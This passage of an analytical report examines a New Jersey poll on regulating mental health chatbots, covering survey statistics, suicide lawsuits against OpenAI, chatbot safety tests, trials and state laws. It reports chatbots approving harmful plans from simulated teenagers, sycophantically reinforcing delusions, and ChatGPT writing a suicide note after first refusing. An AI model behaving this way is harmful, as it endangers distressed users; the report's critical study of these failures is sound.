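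Whether residents are "unified" depends on how the people who did not express support answered. Suppose that 58% supported regulation and 22% were unsure, the same share that was unsure about the governor's performance in September. Opponents would then make up 20%, supporters would outnumber them by almost three to one, and support among people with an opinion would be 74%. Koning's phrase would be only a slight exaggeration. If instead the Eagleton Center offered no "not sure" option and nearly everyone gave an opinion, opponents would make up about 40%, and a three-to-two split is an ordinary political disagreement. The figure Rutgers Health gives is consistent with both cases.

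Agreement between Democrats and Republicans would also help her case. The announcement doesn't give results by party, but the other polls make such agreement likely. Rutgers University found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans want AI strictly regulated, and in the Maryland survey 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported testing AI before use. The exception is the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, where 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government has done too little. Wording may explain this as well, because "the government has done too little" is a criticism of whoever is in office, which in the summer of 2026 was a Republican president. In New Jersey, where the governor is a Democrat, a question about what the state should do might produce a gap of a different size.

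Party positions on AI are also less settled than these majorities suggest. Rutgers University found that between late 2024 and August 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the share of Republicans rose from 45% to 56%. Both parties still wanted strict regulation after these shifts, which lends some support to Koning's reading. But Northeastern University described public attitudes to AI regulation as divided nationwide in 2025, and respondents in the New Jersey poll were not choosing between bills that one party had sponsored and the other had attacked. The result can fairly be described as "a majority, probably in both parties", but calling it "unified" would require knowing how many respondents were opposed.

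## Support among people who have used chatbots for mental health

Nearly three-fourths of people who had used chatbots for mental health supported regulation, and Koning takes this as a sign that using chatbots makes people want more oversight. The gap between these users and other residents is probably real, but its cause is much less certain because the two groups also differ in several other ways.

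### Could the gap be chance?

Rutgers Health doesn't say how many of the 1,568 respondents were prior users, but KFF's national estimate of one in six allows a rough calculation. Suppose that about 260 respondents were prior users, that 74% of them supported regulation, and that support in the full sample was 58%. Support among the other residents, *s*, then has to satisfy

58 = (1/6) × 74 + (5/6) × *s*

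which makes *s* about 55%. The gap between the two groups is 19 points.

With the survey's design effect of 1.70, the margin of error for the prior users is

1.96 × √(1.70 × 0.74 × 0.26 / 260) = 0.07, or 7 points

The margin of error for the other residents is about 3.5 points. Squaring the two groups' margins, adding them and taking the square root gives a margin of about 8 points for the gap, so the true gap would lie between 11 and 27 points.

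The share of prior users in New Jersey may not be one in six. It could be higher, because KFF asked about use in the past year, while the Rutgers researchers seem to have counted any past use. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

| Assumed share of prior users | Number of prior users | Support among other residents | Gap | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78 | 57% | 17 points | ±13 points |
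| One in six | About 260 | 55% | 19 points | ±8 points |
| 30% | 470 | 51% | 23 points | ±6 points |

Chance is a plausible explanation only if the survey included fewer than about 50 prior users. That would be 3% of the sample, far below KFF's 16%.

Some respondents may also have hidden their use. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, found that 63.3% of young Americans who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. People may be more open in an online survey than with their parents, but the Eagleton Center would have counted anyone who hid their use as a non-user. If those people think like other prior users, the gap in support between users and non-users is larger than the survey shows.

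### Does experience make people more supportive?

Koning described the result as "firsthand experience making people more supportive of oversight, not less". Stone said only that support is greater among people who already use AI to ask about mental health. A survey that questions people once can support Stone's statement but not Koning's, because it can't show what users thought before they tried a chatbot. The Rutgers Health announcement doesn't mention any adjustment for age, party or mental health, so the gap is best read as a raw difference between the two groups.

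Several explanations fit a raw difference, and each predicts something that a fuller analysis could check.

| Explanation | What else should be true |
|---|---|
| Bad experiences | Users who found a chatbot unhelpful or alarming support regulation most |
| Reliance | Frequent users support regulation most, including satisfied ones |
| Awareness | Non-users who have heard about the harms support regulation as much as users do |
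| Fewer undecided people | Prior users are also more likely than others to oppose regulation |
| Age or party | The gap shrinks among people of the same age and party |
| Mental health | People with depression or anxiety support regulation whether or not they have used a chatbot |
| Question order | The gap shrinks if the poll asks about regulation before it asks about use |

Experience with AI in general doesn't seem to raise support. In the summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 63% of heavy AI users said the government has done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month. In the spring, the figures were 60% and 67%. Each difference has a margin of error of 9 or 10 points, and the center interviewed mostly the same people both times, so the surveys are only weak evidence that heavy use lowers support. They are much stronger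 evidence against a 19-point gap with heavy users more supportive. Only 6% of heavy users said the government has done too much, compared with 13% of non-users, and heavy users were more likely to say it has done about the right amount.

If the New Jersey gap does come from experience, then, it probably comes from something particular to asking a chatbot about one's mental health.

### Bad experiences and reliance

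McBain and colleagues surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of these users, 25.0% called the advice very helpful, 66.7% somewhat helpful and 8.3% not helpful.

If New Jersey's prior users were just as satisfied, and every dissatisfied one supported regulation while the rest supported it at the same 55% rate as other residents, support among prior users would be 59%, well below 74%. Bad experiences alone would explain the whole gap only if about 42% of prior users had had one.

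Other surveys give little sign that adults are harder to please than teenagers. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), only 5% of adults who use chatbots for health found the information not too helpful or not at all helpful, though the survey covered lab results and diagnoses as well as moods. In the Belgian survey by Bernaerts and colleagues, 14% of the 73 student users found the conversations unhelpful, 33% were neutral and 53% found them helpful. Even using 14% in the same calculation would raise support to only about 61%.

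McBain and colleagues caution that users may rate the advice highly because chatbots flatter them. That is a good reason to doubt the quality of the advice, but it matters less for users' opinions of regulation, which depend on how the conversation seemed to them. A better objection is that someone who received many decent replies and one frightening one could still rate the advice "somewhat helpful", and a survey that asks only for an overall rating would miss the frightening reply.

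Satisfied users who rely on a chatbot could be more supportive of regulation, since they have a strong interest in its being safe. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, the survey led by researchers at Syracuse University, covered 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 from an opt-in panel. About 35% used AI for mental health support at least once in a typical week, and 5.5% were heavy users, such as people who used it every day. The sample as a whole rated human professionals higher than AI, but heavy users rated the two almost equally. Among AI users who had ever seen a professional, 28% said they had gone less often since they started using AI for mental health support.

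Most users are not that attached to chatbots. In the McBain survey, 43% of users asked for advice at least monthly. If the less frequent users were only as supportive as other residents, about 99% of the regular users would have to favor regulation to bring support among all users to 74%. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) surveyed 1,000 adults who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Just 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, while the largest group, 45%, called it a tool like a search engine or calculator. Reliance could also reduce support for regulation, because people who depend on a chatbot may fear that the state will restrict it.

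### Who turns to a chatbot

Prior users may have favored regulation before they ever used a chatbot. Researchers call this selection, meaning that people who choose to do something already differ from those who don't.

Age might explain part of the gap, as KFF found that 28% of adults under 30 had used AI for their mental health. About a fifth of American adults are under 30, so they make up roughly 35% of users and 17% of everyone else. Even if adults under 30 were 20 points more supportive of regulation than older adults, age would add only about 4 points to the gap.

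Young adults may not be more supportive of regulation than older adults. In Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026), 69% of voters under 30 called AI regulation urgent, compared with 84% of those 65 and over. In the Annenberg summer survey, adults under 30 were the most likely to say the government has done too little (74%), but those 65 and over were close behind (70%).

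Young adults are more pessimistic than older adults about chatbots and mental health in particular. Pew Research Center found that 49% of adults under 30 think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and 41% think so for depression. Among people 65 and over, the figure was 32% for each. Young adults are also more likely to use chatbots for emotional support, but Pew's figures don't show that the users themselves are pessimistic. KFF found that only 28% of young adults were users, and 23% told Pew that chatbots do more to help with loneliness, so the users and the optimists could largely be the same people.

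Party affiliation explains even less of the 19-point gap between prior users and other residents. The users in the Rainie and Husser survey were 33% Democrats, 32% Republicans and 29% independents. Even if the parties differed by 22 points, as they did in the Annenberg summer survey, party could produce a 19-point gap only if nearly all prior users were Democrats and nearly all other residents were Republicans.

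Two surveys have linked poorer mental health to using AI for support. In *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, respondents with moderate to severe symptoms of depression or anxiety had 1.71 times the odds of using AI for support, after the researchers adjusted for age, income and other characteristics. (The odds are the number of users divided by the number of non-users.) Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had 2.42 times the odds of being heavy users. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) describes a Rutgers-led survey of 1,500 people aged 18 to 24, in which those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in the past month were 2.2 times as likely as others to have significant symptoms of depression.

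People who have lived with depression may have wanted strict standards for years for anything offered as a treatment for it. Contact with doctors could have the same effect. Young people in the McBain survey who had recently spoken to a physician about their mental health had 1.89 times the odds of having used a chatbot, although the Rutgers-led survey showed no such link with professional care. None of these surveys included questions about regulation, so it is not known whether people with depression favor it more than others do. Of the differences between users and non-users, depression is the one the Rutgers researchers would most need to rule out as an explanation for any difference in support.

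Enthusiasm for AI should have lowered support for regulation among prior users in New Jersey, because enthusiasts are more likely to use chatbots and less likely to want regulation. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 60% of adults who are more excited than concerned about AI use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who are more concerned. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey (2026), 43% of people who expect AI to have a very positive impact said the government has done too little, compared with 83% of those who expect a very negative one. If prior users in New Jersey are mostly enthusiasts, something must have raised their support by more than the 19 points in the illustration. This is the best argument for Koning's reading, but it is weaker if people turn to a chatbot about depression mainly because they can't get a therapist, whatever they think of AI.

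### Awareness, indecision and question order

People who use chatbots may know more about them. Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that people who scored high on a test of AI knowledge called more strongly for regulation. Frequent users held views closer to those of people with low scores. They supported regulation but were more open to a role for the technology companies. Knowing about AI and using it may therefore have different effects, which a poll that records only use cannot separate.

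News about the harms has reached well beyond users. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* reports that 43% of Americans are very concerned about this, up from 35% in June 2025. The share rose faster among adults under 30, from 29% to 45%, which fits the idea that the group with the most users has also paid the most attention.

Prior users may also be less likely to say "not sure", which could explain the whole gap. Suppose every prior user took a side, with 74% for regulation and 26% against, while 26% of other residents were unsure and the rest divided in the same proportions. Support among other residents would then be 74% of 74%, or 55%, the figure in the illustration. Experience would have made people more likely to have an opinion, but not more likely to favor regulation if they had one.

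The Annenberg spring survey offers some support for this explanation, since 24% of non-users were unsure how AI will affect mental health, compared with 11% of heavy users. But hardly anyone in any group was unsure whether the government has done enough. The explanation depends on whether the Eagleton Center offered a "not sure" option. The researchers could test the explanation by publishing the share of prior users who opposed regulation.

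The order of the questions might also affect the answers. A respondent who has just reported asking ChatGPT about panic attacks will answer the next question with that conversation in mind. That could raise or lower support among chatbot users, depending on how the conversation went.

### Helpful, and still in need of rules

A user can value a chatbot's advice and still want rules about crises or about what the company does with the conversation. Kikuchi and colleagues found that nearly all people who used chatbots for health information got some help from it, but only 29% were extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health details with a chatbot, and 26% were not too or not at all comfortable.

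Users know whether a reply made them feel better, but they also can't easily tell whether the advice was sound or how the same chatbot would answer a friend in worse shape. *AI Chatbots as Emerging Tools in Youth Mental Health Help-Seeking* reports interviews with nine New Jersey residents aged 19 to 22. Participants described chatbots as a private and accessible first step but recognized that they could not replace human connection or professional care. The interviews show that people can comfortably hold both views, but nine are too few to show how common this is.

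Researchers have also concluded that young users find chatbot advice helpful and that rules are needed. McBain's team reported that 91.7% of young users found the advice at least somewhat helpful. A month later, in RAND's *Teens Are Turning to Chatbots for Mental Health Help* (2026), a member of the team called for rules to keep teenagers safe.

People who use AI for other purposes also accept rules for it. Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* reports that more than 70% of Americans want the right to deal with a human instead of an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings. Regular users and novices both endorsed the idea. Rutgers University found that 48% of daily AI users are worried about the technology, compared with half of all Americans. Given these surveys, it is unsurprising that most prior users in New Jersey support regulation,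 but the surveys don't explain why prior users support it more than everyone else.

### Separating cause from selection

The easiest improvement would be to use the Eagleton Center's existing survey answers to compare prior users with other residents of the same age, party and education. This would address the explanations that look weakest. Comparing people with similar mental health would require new questions, unless the survey already included some.

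A better design would follow the same people over time. The Eagleton Center could ask its March respondents about regulation again a year later and identify those who had first used a chatbot for their mental health in between. If experience raises support, support should have risen more among these new users than among people who never started. Because each person is compared with their own earlier answers, fixed traits such as a long history of depression can't produce the difference. The Annenberg center re-interviewed 93% of its spring respondents in the summer, which shows that such a study is feasible.

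If 5% of the New Jersey respondents started using chatbots for mental health within a year, a study that followed them would have fewer than 80 new users. Assuming their views on regulation are about as stable as the opinions the Annenberg center tracked, the margin of error on the change in their support would be 12 or 13 points, small enough to detect an effect of 19 points but not one of 5. A new bout of depression could also lead someone both to try a chatbot and to change their mind about regulation, and following people over time would not separate the effect of the depression from that of the chatbot.

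Only random assignment would remove that last difficulty. Researchers can't ethically send distressed people to an untested chatbot, but they already run trials that randomly assign who gets a purpose-built one. Bernaerts and colleagues describe one such four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College. Adding a question about regulation at the end of a trial like this would cost almost nothing, and any difference between the groups beyond sampling error would be an effect of being offered the chatbot. But the result would apply to a carefully supervised program, and most of New Jersey's prior users have probably used something more like ChatGPT.

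## What is known of the harms and benefits of chatbot advice

According to Rutgers Health, the researchers asked about regulation because chatbots may respond inappropriately to mental health questions. Tests published in 2025 leave little doubt that some did. It is much less clear how often this harms people, or how many people get help from a chatbot that they would not get otherwise.

### Two deaths in 2025

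Rutgers Health mentions an unnamed 16-year-old boy and an unnamed 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in 2025. The descriptions match Adam Raine, a high school student in California, and Sophie Rottenberg, a former health policy analyst who was living in Ithaca, New York.

Rottenberg left a ChatGPT log of nearly 1,800 pages, which her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared with reporters for NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). She mostly used the chatbot for tasks such as recipes and cover letters, but she also gave it a prompt, popular on Reddit, that made it act as a therapist called Harry. The prompt included an instruction not to refer her to professionals, according to the television station WKBW. When she wrote that she was having suicidal thoughts, the chatbot still suggested a therapist, medication, a safety plan and 988, the national crisis line.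 It at first refused to write a suicide note for her, but later wrote one. Her human therapist did not know that she was suicidal, and her parents learned of the conversations months after her death.

These details come from the log or her family. The chatbot's role in her death is a matter of judgment. Reiley told NPR that without it her daughter would probably have confided more in real people, and "she might be alive today." In *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (The New York Times, 2025), Reiley wrote that "Harry didn't kill Sophie," but that AI had catered to her daughter's impulse to hide the worst. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue.

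Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him further into despair, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. They also allege that it isolated him from his family, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported their claim that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them.

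OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, described in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says the chatbot directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he reported having had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the parents quoted selected parts of the chats that need more context.

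OpenAI gave the court the transcripts, so the dispute is mainly about how to interpret them. A San Francisco judge combined the case with 12 others in January 2026, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Families were still pursuing their suits there on December 1, when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*.

#### What these cases can show about cause

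A chat log can show what a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without it. The scale of use makes individual cases even harder to interpret. OpenAI reported in 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. NPR calculates that this is about 1.35 million people a week, based on 900 million users. Some of them will die by suicide whatever the chatbot writes. Even a chatbot that prevented more deaths than it contributed to would leave some terrible transcripts, and the people it helped would rarely make the news.

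The number of known deaths therefore doesn't show whether chatbots do more harm than good, though the cases do show that particular failures happen. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read Rottenberg's log for NPR, thought the chatbot had responded to her requests rather than to her state of mind. It never explored why she wouldn't tell her therapist. On this reading, the main danger was that she told ChatGPT instead of a person who could have stepped in, rather than that ChatGPT encouraged her. MedCity News (2025) points out that health care providers must act when a patient expresses suicidal thoughts, an obligation that language models don't have.

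### How chatbots did in tests

In the best-known test, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) posed as three fictional teenagers and asked ten chatbots to approve two bad ideas from each teenager, making 60 requests in all. A depressed 15-year-old girl wanted to stay in her room for a month without human contact, and to join her AI friends "in eternity", a euphemism for suicide. A 16-year-old boy with mania wanted to drop out of school and try cocaine. A 14-year-old boy wanted to take a knife to school and date a 24-year-old teacher. Each conversation lasted 15 to 30 minutes. Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive, pressed them to take a position, and counted only explicit approval.

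Clark counted 19 approvals by the chatbots out of 60, or 32%, but the figures for individual chatbots add up to 20. The extra approval seems to belong to one of the two AI companions, whose average is lower in the text than in the table.

| Chatbot | Type | Ideas approved, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General-purpose chatbot | 1 |
| Gemini | General-purpose chatbot | 1 |
| Life Coach Robin | Customized version of ChatGPT | 1 |
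| Abby | Therapy app | 1 |
| Talkie | Therapy app | 1 |
| Earkick Panda | Therapy app | 3 |
| Shane | Role-play character on Character.AI | 1 |
| Psychologist by Blazeman | Role-play character on Character.AI | 3 |
| Replika | AI companion | 3 |
| Nomi AI | AI companion | 5 |

The headline figure makes the typical chatbot look worse than it was. Nine of the ten approved of the month in the bedroom, which accounts for almost half of all approvals. At least five of the six chatbots that approved only one idea must have approved that one. Nearly all the other approvals came from four chatbots, and some were alarming. Three chatbots supported the girl's wish to join her AI friends, apparently without understanding what it meant, and three supported the date with the teacher, though none approved of cocaine.

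Clark chose the chatbots, played the teenagers and scored the replies alone, and no human therapists faced the same requests. It's hard to imagine a competent therapist approving the request about the teacher, but a few might agree to the one about the bedroom if a teenager pressed them for half an hour.

*We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a study in which Stanford University researchers gave chatbots and therapists the same scenarios. The chatbots did significantly worse, especially when a message suggested a delusion. They responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts 80% of the time, so a person who mentions suicide on five occasions should expect about one inappropriate reply.

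The best-documented cases and part of the test evidence involve GPT-4o, a model that most people can no longer use. Critics called it overly agreeable, and OpenAI removed it from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. GPT-4o was one of the models in the Stanford test. The suits combined with the Raines' also concern GPT-4o, according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*.

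Replies to plain questions about suicide were improving even earlier. Campbell, Babb and colleagues (2025), in *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires*, asked chatbots for help with a suicidal friend in spring 2023 and again in summer 2024. In 2023, only one of the three chatbots gave the 988 number, and none addressed how much danger the friend was in. By 2024, the answers were fuller and emphasized 988.

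By January 2026, experts at a panel described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* thought that ChatGPT and Gemini were good at pointing people to mental health resources. They still judged chatbots unfit for crises because the chatbots didn't consistently recognize when someone was in one. NPR reports that most companies have tightened their safeguards over the past year. The 32% and 80% figures shouldn't be applied to the chatbots of December 2026, but the tests need to be repeated on current models rather than relying on the companies' assurances.

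### How a conversation could do harm

Excessive agreement, which researchers call sycophancy, is the suspected cause with the most evidence. Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people like to hear that they are right. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that companies also want to keep users engaged for as long as possible. A therapist's job includes questioning harmful thoughts, but several of the chatbots in Clark's test raised concerns at first and then gave in when pressed. One replied that it was there "to listen and support you no matter what."

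A chatbot's agreement may be most dangerous when the user is losing touch with reality. Mills Rodrigo describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 chat messages from 19 people, which suggests that users and chatbots build up delusions together. A user may introduce the false belief, and the chatbot then helps to keep it going. Researchers obtained such logs partly through the Human Line Project, a group that collects stories of harm, so the logs are good evidence of how delusions develop but not of how common they are. The group's founder estimates that only about 5% of its cases began with someone looking for therapy. By that estimate, most of the cases fall outside the Rutgers poll, which concerned users "seeking mental health advice".

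Chatbots can also miss hints about suicide. In Clark's test, every chatbot reacted at once to explicit talk of it, but three missed the euphemism even though they had been told that the girl was depressed, had stopped her medication and had cut off her friends. OpenAI told NPR that it now trains ChatGPT to recognize indirect cues and warning signs that emerge over time.

Safeguards may also weaken as a conversation gets longer. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so weeks of intimate talk could outweigh what it learned in training about handling a crisis. The chatbot's eventual agreement to write Rottenberg's note fits this explanation, but a single reversal could have other causes. In response to the risk of long conversations, the National Academy of Medicine panelists suggested that developers limit the length of discussions or reset a chatbot's memory every day.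 The tests provide almost no evidence on whether safeguards weaken over time, because half an hour is short compared with a log of 1,800 pages.

Dependence is the hardest of these harms to identify because it looks much like satisfaction. When the company behind Ash, a purpose-built mental health chatbot, withdrew it from the United Kingdom, some users described themselves as "gutted" or "devastated". They could have been unhealthily attached to the app or upset at losing something that worked. To tell which, a researcher would need to know whether users had withdrawn from friends or given up professional care, and whether they had done so before or after they started using the app.

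### Evidence of benefit

For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is a long wait. MedCity News reports average waits of 67 days for an in-person psychiatric appointment and 43 days for one by video or phone. *Balancing innovation and evidence in the use of AI chatbots* (Bory, 2025) reports that more than a third of Americans live in areas with an official shortage of mental health workers, and that one in four adults with mental illness has an unmet need for treatment. Mills Rodrigo cites a government study which found that 18.1% of adolescents had a major depressive episode in 2023, and that 40% of those received no treatment. These national figures show a need for care, but they do not show whether chatbots meet it.

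The strongest evidence that a chatbot can help is a trial of Therabot that a Dartmouth team published in March 2025. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup’s cartoon panda*, calls it the first known randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment. The participants had diagnoses of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After eight weeks, those with access to Therabot had meaningfully milder symptoms than those without it, and they rated it about as highly as a therapist.

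Because the Therabot trial assigned participants at random, it is much better evidence than any survey of satisfied users. But it compared Therabot only with no Therabot, so some of the improvement may have come from attention or hope, and the result can't show that Therabot works as well as a therapist or better than ChatGPT. The team had also written the training material, and a person monitored every conversation and intervened when a reply was harmful or unsound. People who use ChatGPT don't have that supervision. Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the research, called for larger studies and more caution across the field.

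Other evidence for purpose-built chatbots is weaker. Ash's developers cite trials in which users became less lonely and felt better supported, but those trials had no comparison group. People often start using such an app when they feel at their worst, and many would have improved without it. In January 2026 Wright expected clinically validated chatbots to help some people eventually, but said none existed yet.

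### Would rules push people toward worse tools?

Opponents of strict rules argue that people will go on confiding in AI whatever the law says. They say that if a state puts heavy burdens on companies that openly offer mental health support, the careful ones will leave, and their users will turn to general-purpose chatbots not designed for this. Slingshot AI, which makes the app Ash, made this argument to its users when it blocked the app in Illinois, which had banned AI therapy. The company told them that the law had left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm". Jacobson complained to Shastri that Illinois gave developers no clear way to prove an app safe and effective.

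Slingshot AI withdrew the AI well-being app Ash from the UK in January 2026, when it was uncertain how regulators would classify it. The withdrawal let researchers study where users go for support. For *Support-Seeking After Market Withdrawal of a Purpose-Built AI Well-Being Tool (Ash)*, Stamatis, Kruzan and colleagues (2026) invited 7,415 recent users to take a survey, and 393 responded.

| Support since losing Ash | Used at all | Relied on most |
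|---|---|---|
| General-purpose chatbots | 40.4% | 27.1% |
| None | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| Friends, family or partner | 33.7% | 16.4% |
| Private therapist or counselor | 16.5% | 8.1% |
| Other mental health or well-being apps | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| National Health Service | 14.9% | 4.9% |

People who used general-purpose chatbots mostly chose them because they were instant (78.3%) and cheap or free (73.9%). Only 18.5% said they found them more helpful than the alternatives. About 60% of respondents said their access to support had worsened. Over the past month, 42% had felt worse than usual and 26% had felt better.

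This is the only direct evidence for the argument, and it is weak. The response rate was 5.3%, and the people who answered had used Ash for a median of 10 sessions, compared with 2 for those who didn't, so losing the app may have meant very little to most former users. The researchers had no figures from before the withdrawal, so some of the 40% may already have been using ChatGPT. Four of the five authors worked for Slingshot AI, which wants to sell Ash in Britain again, although they report criticism of the app and acknowledge the conflict of interest. The survey makes it plausible that few people who lose a chatbot go to a therapist instead, but it can't show that losing Ash made anyone worse off.

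The argument also assumes that the tools people turn to are less safe, which Clark's results don't support. ChatGPT and Gemini each approved one harmful idea, while the three therapy apps approved one, one and three. With so few chatbots, the difference means little, but the results give no reason to think that a product is safer because its maker calls it therapy. Stamatis and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 20,000 conversations in which Ash's suicide safeguards worked as designed. That is encouraging about Ash but isn't evidence about other therapy apps.

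Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the bans in Illinois and Nevada, rejects the idea that a shortage of therapists justifies offering people a chatbot. He told Shastri that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist, but that giving a chatbot to someone with suicidal thoughts because there aren't enough clinicians is "such a privileged position." The two sides are partly talking about different people. Slingshot AI built Ash for everyday troubles such as stress, grief and relationship conflict, and Stamatis and colleagues did not measure how ill their respondents were. Hillman's argument is strong for a person in crisis but weaker for someone who wants to talk through a breakup.

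The argument is strongest against a rule that covers only products sold as therapy. A rule that covered any chatbot's reply to a suicidal user would still protect a person who moved from Ash to ChatGPT.

### How often harm and benefit occur

Nobody has a reliable rate for how often chatbot advice harms or helps people. John Torous, a psychiatrist on the National Academy of Medicine panel, said that researchers have no agreed list of the harms chatbots cause and no standard way to measure them. He added that research has concentrated on suicide and neglected less severe but still significant harms. The Human Line Project has collected almost 450 stories of harm, but calculating a rate would also require knowing how many similar people used a chatbot without trouble.

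Trials like Therabot's can measure common benefits, but they are too small to rule out rare harms. If none of *n* participants comes to serious harm, the highest true rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

3 / *n*

If a trial of 300 people found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, which would be 10,000 people among a million users.

The companies hold far more data. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in their conversations each week, but that figure doesn't cover what happened to them afterward. To learn whether the replies helped, researchers would have to follow users over time and compare them with people in similar distress who used no chatbot or a different version of one.

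Even the new safeguards lack public results. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert a user's chosen contact if trained reviewers see a serious safety concern. The company told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins University, called it a step in the right direction, but a small one, since a user can avoid it by opening another account. A careful estimate of harm could also be out of date by the time a legislature reads it, because the population at risk keeps changing. RAND reports that the share of young people asking chatbots for mental health advice rose from about one in eight to about one in five in a single year.

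## The kinds of rule a state can make

Other states' chatbot laws range from requiring an on-screen notice to banning AI therapy. They also differ in which chatbots they cover, and several would probably not apply when an adult confides in ChatGPT.

### Counting the bills

The Rutgers researchers' figure of more than 400 state bills is much higher than other counts, mainly because the counts cover different subjects and periods.

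| Who counted | Bills | Subject | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers researchers | More than 400 | Health-related uses of AI | Since 2025 |
| Stanford HAI | More than 140 | AI in mental health contexts | None given (published July 2026) |
| Shumate | 143 | AI laws that could affect mental health care | January 2022 to May 19, 2025 |
| JCOTS | About 100 | Chatbots | 2026 |

The figure of 143 bills comes from *Governing AI in Mental Health* (Shumate, 2025), a review of all 50 states. The search paired words such as "chatbot" with words such as "mental" or "health care" and returned 793 bills. Reviewers discarded 523 as irrelevant and 124 as duplicates or outdated versions, then dropped three more on a closer reading. Of the 143 left, only 28 explicitly mentioned mental health. Another 79 had foreseeable consequences for it, and 36 were broad laws that might touch on it. A researcher who defined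 the subject more strictly could therefore have reported 28 bills from the same search.

The Stanford HAI figure is probably the same 143, rounded down. If so, it leaves out 2026, when legislatures turned to chatbots in particular. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts around 100 chatbot bills in 34 states that year and 16 that became law. In Shumate's review, 20 of the 143 bills had become law, in 11 states, although many legislatures were still in session.

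The contents of the bills have also changed. Only eight of Shumate's 143 bills required a plan for responding to suicidal users. By August 2026, JCOTS listed such a plan among the standard provisions of state chatbot bills, along with notices that the chatbot isn't human and stricter protections for minors.

### Bans on AI therapy

A ban on AI therapy reserves therapy for licensed professionals. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. It defines therapy as any service to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioral health. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy.

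Illinois therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but they may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, detect clients' emotions, or draw up treatment plans without their review. The state's licensing department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending partly on the degree of harm. The act took effect in August 2025.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) contains two rules for companies. The first bars them from offering an AI system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. The second bars them from stating or implying that an AI system can provide such care, and from programming one to call itself a therapist, counselor or psychiatrist. This second rule applies to every AI system, including general-purpose chatbots. The maximum penalty is $15,000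 per violation, and the law has been in force since July 1, 2025.

Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do a school counselor's mental health work. But it orders a state agency to publish advice for people who turn to AI for mental health help, so legislators evidently expected residents to keep doing so.

Tennessee, Vermont and Rhode Island have since restricted what AI may do in mental health care or how companies may advertise it, according to KFF's *Different State Regulatory Approaches Reflect Open Questions About AI Mental Health Tools*.

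### Bans on posing as a licensed professional

A state can let chatbots discuss mental health and forbid them only from posing as licensed professionals. California already made it a crime for an unlicensed person to use titles that imply a license to practice medicine. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) lets licensing boards enforce such rules against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses those titles in its advertising or replies. It also prohibits wording that implies a licensed human is giving the advice.

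The boards can seek a court order, and each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. The act sets no dollar penalty of its own. It took effect on January 1, 2026, because it was not an urgency measure.

This type of law is narrow. It would bar a chatbot from signing its messages "MD" but not from giving the same advice without the title. States may not always need a new statute to act against false titles. JCOTS reports that Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot called Emilie that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

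### Disclosure rules and crisis protocols

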